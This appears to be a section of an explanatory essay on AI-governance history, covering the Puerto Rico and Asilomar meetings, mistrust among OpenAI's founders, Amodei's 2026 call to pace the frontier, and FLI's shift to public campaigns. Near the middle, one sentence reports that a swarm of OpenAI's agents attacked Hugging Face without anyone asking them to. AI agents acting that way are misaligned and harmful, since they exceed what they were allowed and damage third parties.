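The Puerto Rico meeting may have made OpenAI's founding somewhat easier, but there is no good evidence that it caused it. Musk spent a weekend there with Sutskever and the founders of DeepMind, at a meeting designed to make people take advanced AI seriously, and perhaps left with a better idea of whom to hire and whom to worry about. But neither of Altman's emails mentions the meeting, and both he and Musk had other reasons to act. Musk was already warning the public about AI in August 2014, and Google's purchase of DeepMind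 in January of that year was publicly known.

### Rivals after Asilomar

Meeting Hassabis in Puerto Rico did not make Musk trust him. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk and Hassabis sat on the same superintelligence panel at Asilomar in 2017, and later that year Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Musk was worried Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

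Sutskever and Brockman had the same worry about Musk. In an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they told him he had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They also wondered whether Altman's wish to be chief executive had to do with "political goals". Within two years of setting out to keep AI out of the wrong hands, OpenAI's founders doubted whether they could trust each other with it.

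Musk left OpenAI in 2018. Amodei and several colleagues later left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed FLI's pause letter, and four months later he launched xAI to build the kind of systems the letter covered.

None of this necessarily breaks the Race Avoidance principle, which forbids cutting corners but not starting companies. A new company might even raise standards. Amodei says that was the plan for Anthropic, and he explains how it was supposed to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

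Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It may well work, but it relies on competition to achieve what the Asilomar guests wanted companies to achieve by cooperating. He also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

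Reasonable evidence suggests that safety entered the companies' plans. Anthropic reports that more than 16 leading AI companies committed to safety and security plans before the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Anthropic published its own plan in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. But it also argued that governments needed to enforce openness about these plans, which suggests it didn't expect voluntary promises to be enough.

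Some of the promises did not last. By July 2026 FLI was publishing grades for companies led by its former guests. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) reports that Anthropic came top with a C plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI failed. It also reports that FLI's reviewers found companies had quietly dropped promises to pause if they came near dangerous capabilities. This is a blogger's summary of a campaigning organisation's report, but the finding matters because a promise to pause is one of the few that would make a company give up its lead.

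The Future of Life Institute says the Asilomar Principles have become one of the most influential sets of principles for governing AI. Many people have quoted them, but no published document from these four companies' leaders identifies a decision that a company made differently because of the Race Avoidance principle.

The evidence fits both common views of the meetings, that they helped and that they backfired. The safety plans and the research that FLI's grants paid for suggest that they helped. But OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously and concluded that they should build the technology first, which suggests that the meetings backfired. The meetings can't fully explain what such people did later, though, because DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI before FLI existed, and Amodei was working on safety in 2016, before he went to Asilomar.

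### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement that included authoritarian states.

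The second step is close to what the Asilomar guests had approved nine years earlier. Amodei's proposal suggests that the companies had not been cooperating as the principle recommended. He also says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The guests had voted for cooperation without settling whether competition law would allow it.

The other three leaders quickly expressed support, but they promised very different things.

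| Leader | Response in September 2026 | Specific commitment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed slowing down | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals did |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Matched the promise on evaluators |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Expressed support | None reported |
| Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None reported |

Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reproduces Altman's post, and the blogger Alberto reports Hassabis's support in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and Musk mentioned no policy. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

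Giving outside evaluators access is a real concession. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. With that access, they could notice if a company cut corners, but their presence alone wouldn't slow it down.

By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further. It would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop others, and would delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Keeping up the 14-day wait as AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. The six-week delay to the training run would put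 off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These figures come from a very uncertain model, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Even so, they suggest that the two measures would slow Anthropic only slightly.

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, both from the summer of 2026, and doesn't credit the Asilomar meeting. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

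Company employees also acted before their leaders did. In July more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause (Fortune, 2026).

The four leaders had met and discussed these dangers in 2017, which may have made it easier for them to agree in public, though this is a guess and they had plenty of other contact. They also had commercial reasons to be cautious about cooperation, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares their position with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on DNA, and argues that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint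 that scientific rivals may.

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) complained on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since. This was slightly unfair to Altman, who, according to Alberto, had replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

### From private meetings to public campaigns

FLI had meanwhile changed its own approach, starting with another meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2019. Guests there discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) openly, and FLI called the meeting "Beneficial AGI", whereas in 2015 it had chosen the least alarming title it could think of.

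Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, wrote that FLI wanted to look further ahead because many groups had started working on the safety of present and near-future AI. FLI hoped to go beyond reducing risks and explore how to design AGI to create the best future for humanity. *Beneficial AGI Participants* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) lists Daniela Amodei, who managed a research team at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. FLI's focus on designing AGI well is some evidence for the critics' view, since FLI was treating building the technology as a worthwhile goal.

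The most recent gathering listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Events work* page took place in March 2019, though the list may be out of date. The institute still says that meetings of experts can significantly improve "common understanding".

But Tegmark was losing confidence that understanding would be enough. In July 2022 he told Wiblin and Harris that AI was in the "worst-case scenario" he had hoped to avoid. Powerful systems had turned out to be easy to build and hard to understand, and they could make a lot of money. He found it hard to imagine humanity pausing to make them safe. He also compared technology companies to tobacco companies, which had grown rich enough to influence the governments that were supposed to regulate them.

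Eight months later FLI published its letter calling for a pause. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark said progress had been much faster than many people expected. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought machines with such a command of language were decades away, and then OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no company paused. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom", and said corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause but that no company could pause alone.

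In another interview that year, Tegmark called this kind of trap "Moloch", after the god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children. Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, complained that Tegmark used folklore to explain ordinary competition between capitalist companies. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because the folklore obscures a familiar remedy, which is for governments to regulate the companies.

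Tegmark later put more emphasis on regulation. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. By January 2026 the campaign had more than 130,000 signatures, according to Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l'AI*. Tegmark had also supported a satirical advertising campaign in San Francisco for a company called "Replacement AI", and had gone to the Vatican to help draft an appeal to the Pope. In July 2026, on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he called for American regulation.

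This was almost the opposite of FLI's method in 2015. FLI could now ask for much more in public, but it could no longer expect everyone to agree. Its first letter had asked nobody to slow down, whereas a company leader could hardly sign the 2025 statement without promising to give up much of the company's plans. Key4biz describes a split between people who want to make AGI safe and people who would rather nobody built it, and reports that growing polarisation has made some foundations and companies more cautious.

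Tegmark argues that private persuasion worked up to a point, but that competition then limited its effect. He told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all understood the danger but didn't trust each other. Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»*, a Greek report of the interview, quotes him comparing their position to a Greek tragedy in which each man understands the curse but can't break it. He said the rest of the world had to help them escape, and accused Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of breaking earlier promises.

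The emails about OpenAI support much of this explanation, since the people who wrote them were plainly afraid of both AI and each other. The explanation also suits Tegmark, because it lets him blame the race without concluding that his meetings failed. But it doesn't fit Amodei very well. In 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause would have made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Even after calling for a slowdown, he thought stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He had known the arguments for a decade and was worried enough to start a company around them, but he still disagreed with Tegmark about what to do.
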